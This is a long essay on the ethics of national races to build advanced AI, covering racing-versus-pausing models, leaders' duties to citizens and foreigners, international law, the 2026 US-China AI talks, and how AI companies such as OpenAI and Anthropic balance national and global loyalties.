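The racer's doubts about verification are more convincing, at least in the long run. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes a treaty on all military AI unlikely to succeed. They think a treaty on superintelligence is easier, because building superintelligence would take enormous data centers that satellites can see. But they admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence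 on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore delay superintelligence by years rather than decades, though those years could be very valuable if researchers used them to solve alignment.

A large enough prize for winning makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again. If winning alone were worth 6 in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, racing would again be better whatever the rival did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that leads in AI don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a racer who expects progress to speed up can answer that even a lead of a few months will eventually be decisive.

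### Which disagreements are about values

Many arguments between hawks and doves are about facts, such as how likely we are to lose control of advanced AI. Two American nationalists can disagree about racing because one puts that risk at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. If the risk were negligible and an American lead would benefit the world, a cosmopolitan might also want the United States to race. To find out whether a dispute is factual, we can ask each side what it would advise if the other's estimates were right. A hawk who would sign a treaty if inspections worked doesn't disagree with the dove about how much foreigners count. Disputes over export controls are often factual too, since both sides may want to slow a dangerous rival but disagree about whether the controls will do so.

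The clearest disagreement that would remain is over whether a state should pause while its rival keeps racing. In the moratorium model, suppose that two evenly matched states are racing under the conditions in the first row, and one of them pauses. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control itself. A nationalist with a *C* of 5 would refuse to pause, while a cosmopolitan would agree to it because three percentage points of risk to everyone alive matter far more than one country's chance of coming first.

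*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of a similar conflict. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20.

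But the two outcomes are not equally bad for everyone. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is then a 2 percent risk of extinction and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance. By going ahead, the United States raises everyone's risk of extinction by eight percentage points to spare its own people Chinese dominance. Brazilians have little reason to welcome this, because if the American project succeeds, they will probably be under American dominance instead.

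People who agree on the facts and on how much foreigners count can also disagree about whether domination is as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". Two equally patriotic Americans could disagree about that slogan, so this disagreement is about values but not about partiality.

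Finally, the two advisers would disagree about what a government owes to countries that cannot bargain with it. If the catastrophe in the minister's example would kill everyone, and each life is valued at $7 million, her extra percentage point of risk costs each person $70,000. Even at a tenth of that value, the United States would owe Brazil's roughly 210 million people about $1.5 trillion. The nationalist would pay nothing, since Brazil cannot force the United States to pay. A cosmopolitan who took the debt seriously would probably find that keeping the testing rule costs less than paying it.

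## What national leaders owe their own people and everyone else

A president who wanted to compensate Brazil for the risks of an AI race would face the objection that the money isn't hers. She may give her own salary to strangers, but taxpayers gave her control of the budget for their benefit. Similarly, a private citizen may risk her own safety out of kindness to foreigners, but a president who does so also risks the safety of millions of people who rely on her for protection.

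Role morality is the set of permissions and duties that a person has by holding an office or profession. Holding an office clearly changes some of what a person may do. A judge may send a burglar to prison, which a private citizen may not do, but she may not go easy on her own brother as a private citizen might. It is less clear whether holding office gives a national leader more freedom to favor compatriots than ordinary citizens have, and whether she may endanger foreigners when ordinary citizens may not.

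### The leader as the citizens' trustee

George Kennan, the American diplomat who first proposed containing the Soviet Union, thought that office makes a great difference. "Government is an agent, not a principal," he wrote in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985). Its main duty is therefore to the interests of the society it represents, which he listed as military security, the integrity of political life and the people's well-being. Spelled out, the trustee argument is roughly this:

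1. A leader's power belongs to the citizens, who lend it to her for their own protection and benefit.
2. Someone who holds power on behalf of others may use it only for the purpose for which they lent it.
3. So a leader may not give up her citizens' security for the sake of foreigners.

This argument doesn't depend on any special tie between compatriots. A lawyer must put her client first even if she dislikes him, and a president who felt nothing for her country would still owe it her loyalty. Someone who rejects every other defense of national partiality could therefore accept this one.

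The German sociologist Max Weber reached a similar view of leaders for different reasons. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he contrasted an ethic of conviction, in which people do what is right and leave the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, in which they must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. He thought politicians need the second because they use force and deal with people who may be wicked. By that standard, a president who slowed AI development on principle and then lost her country's independence to a rival couldn't excuse herself by blaming the rival.

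But deaths in Brazil are foreseeable results too, and the ethic of responsibility doesn't determine how much they count. Weber had addressed that separately in his 1895 inaugural lecture at Freiburg, where he held that a German state's economic policy could have only a German standard of value. He also thought that a civil servant's honor lies in faithfully carrying out orders, even ones he believes are wrong, while a political leader must take personal responsibility for what she does. A president who says her mandate forced her to race is therefore offering a civil servant's defense, which Weber did not allow political leaders.

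Kennan himself didn't think the trustee argument justified every contest with a rival. In the same essay he warned of two supreme dangers: war between the great industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. He thought the worst the Soviet Union could do to Americans, short of nuclear war, would be a far smaller tragedy than either. He concluded that the national interest alone was reason enough to put those dangers first.

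### Buchanan on the state as a club

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against the view of the state behind the trustee argument. *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention* (1999) asks whether a government may spend its citizens' money, and risk its soldiers' lives, to stop a massacre abroad. It seems that it may not if the state is what Buchanan calls a discretionary association, which people set up for their mutual benefit and could have chosen not to set up. The government would then be only the members' agent, and strangers would have no claim on it.

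Buchanan replies that people have duties to strangers before they form any association. He thinks everyone must help ensure that all people have institutions that protect their basic rights, provided that the burden isn't excessive. Citizens can't lose this duty by forming a state, especially when the state is their best means of fulfilling it. The officers of a rowing club owe their members boats and a dock, but if a stranger is drowning beside the dock, they should take a boat out regardless of the club's rules.

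A defender of the trustee argument can answer that citizens should decide how generous to be, and that a president who is generous without asking takes that decision away from them. This is a good reason for her to seek their approval before spending a great deal on foreigners, but it doesn't show that she must ignore foreigners until her citizens approve. Buchanan can also accept that she owes her citizens more than she owes anyone else, since he rejects only the claim that nobody else's interests count.

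Even the view that Buchanan rejects gives little support to a government racing to build advanced AI. On that view, a government may have no right to spend its citizens' money on foreigners, but it doesn't follow that it is allowed to harm foreigners to win the race.

### Trustees of humanity

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2011), the Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own citizens, and must therefore consider effects abroad even if no treaty requires it. He compares sovereignty in the past to owning a large estate separated from its neighbors by rivers or deserts, and sovereignty today to owning an apartment in a crowded building. The apartment's owner may furnish it as she likes, but she should talk to the neighbors before she removes a wall.

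Three duties follow, which would apply to the minister's testing rule in this way:

- **To hear outsiders.** Before she drops the rule, the government asks other countries how the decision would affect them, and lets their experts challenge its estimate of the risk.
- **To weigh their interests.** She may still put her own citizens first, but she must treat harm abroad as a real cost. If two policies serve her citizens equally well, she must choose the one that is better for foreigners.
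- **To give reasons.** She explains publicly why the benefit justifies the risk, in terms that a Brazilian could check.

The obvious weakness is that a government could go through all three steps and race anyway. Benvenisti doesn't say how much a foreigner's life should count, so a minister could count it as a hundredth of a compatriot's and claim to have weighed it. The duties still have some force, because a government that has to publish its estimate will find it harder to rely on one that its own scientists reject. According to Opinio Juris' *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), which sets out the theory, hearing the people affected also makes decisions better informed and more egalitarian.

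The word "trustee" also has a bad history, because European empires claimed to hold power over conquered peoples for those peoples' own good. Benvenisti answers that his theory gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions but gives the state no right to intervene in theirs. This is a good answer, and it applies to AI, where a government that says it is racing to build advanced AI on humanity's behalf would have to ask the rest of humanity first.

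Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent defend a stricter theory in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). A fiduciary is someone, such as a guardian or a company director, who holds power over other people's interests and must use it for their sake. Like Kant, Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that nobody may treat people as mere means or subject them to arbitrary power. They think international law entrusts states with authority on these terms, so a state never has authority to dominate people, however much its citizens would gain. *Mandatory Multilateralism* (2019) adds that states sometimes have a legal duty to negotiate and decide together about problems that concern them all. If a worldwide risk from AI is such a problem, a government that imposes that risk without trying to negotiate has exceeded its authority, even if it estimated the risk honestly.

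### Whether citizens can authorize what they may not do

The trustee argument can be turned against racing without any appeal to humanity:

1. A leader's authority to act for her citizens comes from the citizens.
2. People can't give someone else a permission that they don't have.
3. Citizens may not endanger foreigners' lives merely to gain an advantage.
4. So they can't authorize a leader to do it for them.

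The second premise is familiar from ordinary trusts. A pension fund manager must try to earn good returns for the pensioners, but she may not poison a river to increase those returns, because the pensioners had no right to poison it either. The third premise rests on the limits on harming outsiders, which are much stricter than the limits on favoring one's own people.

A judge may lock up a burglar and a private citizen may not, which looks like a counterexample to the second premise. However, citizens may together set up fair courts, because private punishment would be biased and violent. Those courts also protect the burglar when somebody robs him. So people can create new permissions by acting together, but they have to be able to justify them to the people affected. Another country's race for AI gives Brazilians no such protection.

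The philosopher Arthur Applbaum examines this kind of excuse in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), a book about lawyers, politicians and others whose jobs involve working against people. One of his main examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who put criminals to death for Louis XVI, then beheaded Louis for the Revolution, and later beheaded many of the revolutionaries. Applbaum imagines Sanson defending himself as a professional who is only doing his job. But a killing described as an execution is still a killing, and somebody has to justify it. Applbaum concludes that a role ordinarily can't make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong.

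He doesn't condemn all adversaries. Boxers may hit each other because both have agreed to fight. Opposing lawyers may each argue one side if such trials are fair to the people involved and tend to reach the truth. By these standards, two countries may compete to develop better medicines with AI, since patients everywhere gain. A race that adds to everyone's risk of death doesn't meet these standards, because people outside the competing countries, such as Brazilians, never agreed to take part and the race doesn't serve them.

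A leader could admit that racing to build advanced AI wrongs foreigners and say that she must do it anyway. Michael Walzer defends something like this in *Political Action* (1973), with the case of a politician who orders the torture of a prisoner to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the politician does what he ought to do and is still guilty of a wrong. But this defense works only when the leader is averting a disaster, so it can't excuse a bid for wealth or prestige. It is also much weaker if she doesn't know whether there is a disaster to avert.

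Holding office does turn some of the citizens' permissions into duties for their leader, though. Citizens may defend themselves, so their leader may defend them, and she usually has to. A pacifist may choose not to resist an attacker, but if she becomes president, she may not leave everyone else undefended against an invader. Office also leaves her much less free to be generous with what belongs to the citizens. It doesn't permit her to do to foreigners what no citizen may do.

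### Deciding whether to race against an uncertain rival

These accounts give different advice to a president who doesn't know what her rival intends. Suppose that she leads the earlier example's nation of 340 million people, in a world of 8.2 billion, and thinks there is a chance, *q*, that the rival is racing for dominance. The other numbers are again invented:

- If the rival is racing, holding back adds 30 percentage points to the chance that her country loses its independence, which would cost each citizen half the value of a life.
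- If the rival isn't racing, holding back costs nothing.
- Racing adds three percentage points to the risk that everyone dies.

A trustee who counts only her citizens compares an expected loss from not racing of 0.3 × 1/2 × *q*, or 0.15*q* of a life per citizen, with a loss of 0.03 from racing. She races if *q* is above 20 percent. Under the trustee argument, then, she may race against a rival that is probably harmless, though she doesn't have to assume the worst about it.

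Weber would say she is partly responsible for *q*, since her own racing may provoke the rival. The calculation above leaves this out, but a leader who answers for foreseeable results must include it.

On Buchanan's view, foreigners must count for something. With 23.1 foreigners for each citizen and an outsider weight of *w*, she should race only if

0.15*q* > 0.03(1 + 23.1*w*).

If *w* is 0.1, she should race only if *q* is above 66 percent. If *w* is more than about 0.17, she shouldn't race even if she is certain that the rival is racing.

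Benvenisti's theory sets no value for *w*, but it would require the leader to publish her estimate of *q* and ask other countries to comment before she decides. They might know something about the rival that she doesn't, or offer to host inspectors whom both sides trust. Criddle and Fox-Decent would also have her try to negotiate before exposing everyone to the risk.

For Applbaum, the first question is why a national leader is racing. If she wants an advantage, she may not impose a three percent risk of death on Brazilians, whatever the value of *q*. If she wants to defend her country, Brazilians are still bystanders, though she might be able to justify imposing a very small risk on them when an attack is nearly certain. A three percent risk would mean about 246 million expected deaths, most of them in countries that threaten nobody, which is very hard to justify when an attack is only suspected.

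The experts a national leader might consult disagree, particularly about the speed of the race to build artificial general intelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals are able to do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument seems to support openness more than speed, since a fast race in secret would leave each side unsure what the other's more powerful technology could do.

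James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI would let a country disarm or safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a nuclear power that holds back is in much less danger than the example assumes. Suppose holding back adds 5 percentage points, rather than 30, to the chance of losing independence. The expected loss is then at most 0.025 of a life per citizen, which is less than the 0.03 lost by racing, so even a trustee who ignores foreigners should hold back. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities. A mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead one of them to attack first.

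Information about the rival is therefore very valuable. If *q* is 50 percent, a trustee who counts only her citizens will race, with an expected loss of 0.03 of a life per citizen. If she could learn the rival's intentions for certain, she would race only half the time, and her expected loss would fall to 0.015. Across 340 million citizens, the information would save an expected 5.1 million lives. So even Kennan's kind of leader has a strong reason to talk to the rival and to let the rival see enough to be reassured.

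### What international law may already require

Some of these duties may already be law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, for roughly these reasons:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It holds that if an activity could cause serious and irreversible harm, states may not delay preventive measures just because the science is uncertain.
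2. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally agree that the risk isn't zero.
3. Under human rights law, states must take active steps to protect the right to life.
4. So they must take active steps against this risk.

Lawyers still dispute the first premise, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact content is unsettled. The principle could also be used to defend racing, since a government might call racing a precaution against permanent foreign rule. The third premise does not clearly cover foreigners. The main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that states must also consider people abroad whose lives their activities foreseeably and directly affect.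 The United States has long denied that the treaty binds it outside its territory, and China has signed but never ratified it.

The law on harm across borders may be a better basis. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft articles on hazardous activities, which cover even "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A state would have to assess the risk before authorizing such an activity, notify the countries likely to be harmed, and consult them about prevention. These duties closely resemble Benvenisti's. But the articles aren't a binding treaty, and they apply only to harm through physical consequences. They might cover harm from a virus engineered with an AI model's help, but they wouldn't cover domination by a foreign power.

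The International Court of Justice treats the duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other countries as binding on all states. Its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change also uses the phrase "trustees of humanity". Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, sees this as support for his theory, because the opinion rejects the idea that states are responsible only to their own people. That reading is fair, but the court used the phrase when discussing future generations and greenhouse gases, and advisory opinions don't bind states. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a research project on Benvenisti's theory goes further, concluding that the law already imposes unacknowledged duties to outsiders.

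A government that races to develop advanced AI without assessing the risk to other countries has a weak legal position, but no court is likely to stop it. Existing law gives more support to a duty to assess that risk and consult those countries than to a duty to hold back.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these their first AI dialogue, although officials from the two countries had also met about AI in Geneva in 2024. President Xi then visited Washington, and before their main meeting President Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding that this was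 China's position too. Yet Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The two governments then published lists of what they had agreed, and the lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh of eight items, uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention that agreement.

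Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) finds no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

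The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

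The most important claim came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who said in a television interview a day later that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese report of the meeting doesn't mention this, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

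| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Written, in September | Written, in September |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Written, in September | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not among the written agreements of September | Xi's proposal, in the written report of November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent in November | Not mentioned |

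AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The first wording would require a person to approve every missile that an automatic defense system fires at an incoming drone, while the second would require approval only for the launch of a campaign, and AI could choose the targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

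Governments can do better than this. When Xi met President Biden in Peru in 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. That promise covered much less, but each government could quote the other's account.

A trustee in Kennan's sense should welcome the incident channel, as the nationalist adviser would. But the talks seem to have done much less to show either country what the other intends. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He said the military agreement had nothing to do with this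 competition. That is doubtful, because a country that fears it is falling behind has more reason to let its weapons act without waiting for human approval.

Countries outside the talks got even less. Neither list of September's agreements includes them in the dialogue or requires anyone to warn them. If an American AI system escaped human control, Washington could tell Beijing through the new channel without telling Brazil. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, to which Brazil also belongs.

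## AI companies between humanity and the nation

AI companies can't defend favoring their own country the way a president can. Nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic, so the trustee argument doesn't give either company a duty to put Americans first. A company's ties to its country are looser than a president's. It has to obey the country's laws, and it probably owes something in return for the courts, roads and universities it relies on. But several AI companies have also promised to serve humanity as a whole, and a promise creates a special obligation even when it is made to everyone.

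### OpenAI's promises and its turn to Washington

OpenAI made the most explicit promises. In its 2018 Charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

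This promise has no condition about nationality. A French, Canadian or Chinese project could qualify if it shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't explain who would judge a rival's values. Even so, it is hard to think of a promise a company could make that would be less partial to its own country.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2016 that the United States was the greatest country in the world but that there were things OpenAI would never do with the Defense Department (Biddle 2025, *Open AI’s Pitch to Trump*). For years OpenAI's rules barred customers from using its products for "military and warfare" purposes. The company deleted that ban in January 2024 without announcing it.

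Six months later, Altman argued in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and AI led by authoritarian governments, which would use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). He wanted an American-led coalition with better security, more data centers and a common export policy. This is compatible with the Charter, since Altman claimed that a democratic lead would be better for everyone. But it makes a project's country matter in a way the Charter didn't, because a careful project in an authoritarian country would now be a threat rather than a candidate for help.

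OpenAI's next step is harder to reconcile with the Charter. In March 2025 its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan, under a quotation from President Trump about sustaining America's "global dominance". He proposed sorting countries into three tiers:

- **Tier I:** American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let American chips leak to rivals. They would get the freest access.
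- **Tier II:** countries that have failed to stop such leaks. They would face stricter security rules until they improved.
- **Tier III:** China and a few countries aligned with it. The United States would bar them from "democratic AI systems" altogether.

The tiers follow American interests more closely than democratic values. They put allies in Tier I whatever their form of government, and put democracies that are careless with chips in Tier II. Tier III goes beyond what defense requires, since it would keep AI from a hospital in Chengdu as well as from the Chinese army. One principle in the filing would protect outsiders by ruling out governments' use of AI "to threaten or coerce other states". Taken literally, this would restrain the United States too, but Lehane didn't suggest how anyone could enforce it against the country that leads in AI.

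In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help foreign governments build data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. The partners also commit to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, in the United States. The first of three guiding principles in OpenAI's statement on the program's security is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". The day after the launch, Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning American technology from the chips up to the applications. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, quotes this testimony. Other countries may well gain from such deals, but they would also depend on technology that the US government can cut off.

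### What OpenAI changed in 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, sets out five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. An article reposted by index.vn calls this a 180-degree shift because OpenAI no longer mentions its fiduciary duty to humanity or its promise to assist a rival. Both are indeed missing from the new text, but it keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" in nearly the same words.

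The article also infers that OpenAI would put competing ahead of giving everyone access to AI, but the text doesn't support this. Altman's example is that the company might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". By resilience he means society's defenses against dangers such as engineered pathogens, so he is describing a limit on access for safety. He also expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This partly replaces the old promise but is much weaker, because a company can collaborate on safety while still competing, and Altman names no event that would oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

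It is also doubtful that the new principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary for-profit structure, points to the agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to get that conversion approved. These agreements require the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The promise to assist a rival may therefore still bind OpenAI, and the campaign has asked the company to confirm this and explain what it has done to prepare.

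The patriotic language of 2025 had faded as well. The April principles don't name any country. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) wanted the US government to take a leading role in setting common international standards, but it also suggested that policymakers consider international bodies to coordinate on the most serious risks. The agenda doesn't mention China.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

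Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, connects that purpose to American power by arguing for a coalition of democracies. In February 2026, he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where they helped analyze intelligence and plan operations. It had also pressed for strong export controls on chips and given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

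The statement was nonetheless a refusal. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

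The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The formal designation arrived on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to challenge it in court and to keep supplying the department at nominal cost during the transition, so that American forces would not lose important tools during major combat operations.

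The courts have divided, partly because the department relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that neither the Constitution nor the law in question lets the government impose such penalties mainly because a company criticized its views (Fortune, 2026). In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law concerned suppliers who might sabotage a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

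On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company had kept both limits, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

### Whom the limits protect

A company that refuses its own government isn't necessarily acting for humanity. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers people in the United States, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He argues that today's AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and would put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk", but adds that such weapons may later prove critical to national defense. An unreliable weapon would probably endanger foreign civilians most, so they benefit from the refusal too, but he doesn't give their safety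 as a reason.

OpenAI's contract with the department raises a similar problem. Altman announced it on February 27, just as the government was shutting Anthropic out, and said it reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objects that outsiders could not check this claim because OpenAI released only fragments of the contract. After criticism, Altman quoted an added clause barring the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Brad Carson, a former Army official who cofounded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that the wording would restrain anyone. OpenAI answered that its engineers and technical safeguards would help keep the department to its commitments. Both sides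 were arguing about how well the contract protected Americans.

OpenAI later widened the protection a little. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI refuses to support a government's mass surveillance of its own population "or other people within its jurisdiction". This covers a Brazilian student in Boston but not her parents in São Paulo. OpenAI also rules out help with war crimes and other gross human rights violations, which protects people everywhere, but it doesn't rule out offensive military operations.

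These principles contain the company's fullest attempt to reconcile its two loyalties. OpenAI writes that its duty is "to all of humanity", so its interests are broader than those of any one government. But it gives the United States a "distinctive role", partly because being based there gives it a "civic reason" to work with American institutions. This reason is agent-relative but modest, since it supports cooperation, not dominance. The company relies much more on the claim that decisions about force belong to governments that answer to their own publics. That is a good reason for a private company not to overrule voters, but democratic accountability gives little protection to the people abroad against whom a government uses force, because they are not among its voters.

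A US government order in June 2026 showed how weak foreigners' position is. The government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the security flaw behind the order was minor and that the government had not followed a fair and transparent process, but it did not object to sorting people by nationality.

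Developers in India lost access to the models overnight, Constantin reports. The US government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more closely with officials, according to MeriTalk. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to release its latest model only to vetted partners. A country that joins the American AI stack thus relies on the US government as well as the company, and the company can't promise what the government will do.

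### Google, DeepSeek and Mistral

Google weakened a promise that had protected outsiders more directly. The AI principles it adopted in 2018 listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a promise to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Neither the old rule on surveillance nor the new promise distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, but the new promise leaves Google much more room to decide what it permits.

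The Chinese developer DeepSeek presents its pursuit of AGI as driven by curiosity rather than national duty. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more patriotic in a 2024 interview, arguing that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever and that China should contribute to the world's technology instead of free riding on it. Foreigners can welcome this kind of national ambition, and people everywhere have been able to download DeepSeek's models. The license for its earlier models forbade military use, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a standard license that places no limits on use. It may have dropped the ban only because developers prefer standard licenses.

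Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and warned that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. He was writing on behalf of a competitor, but his worry about compulsion is reasonable. A Chinese company that rejected a military request could hardly expect to sue its government and win, as Anthropic did in California. We could therefore infer less about its loyalties from its compliance than from an American company's.

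Mistral, the leading French developer, advertises AI that anyone can run and adapt, and offers Europeans a way to depend less on American suppliers. In 2025 it also announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military AI, and Constantin reports that Mistral has been building defense models. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that wanted to refuse a military use would have to rely on its contract. Mistral appeals to Europeans' wish to protect themselves from dependence, and the American order of June 2026 made that appeal more persuasive. The appeal is also good for business, so it is hard to tell how far the company is acting from loyalty to Europe.

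### Three readings of the companies' behavior

OpenAI says that a national lead is a means to benefiting humanity. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Biddle that working closely with the US government is critical to the company's mission because the United States is "uniquely positioned" to shape global norms for safe and beneficial AI. Anthropic and Google reason similarly. This is a value-superiority claim, and defending it requires considering a world in which no country leads, a possibility Altman dismissed in one sentence.

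Hendrix questions whether the United States can be the home of "democratic AI" while its own democracy is in trouble. He cites Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who argues that technology companies supporting the Trump administration are helping to unravel an international order based on law and democracy.

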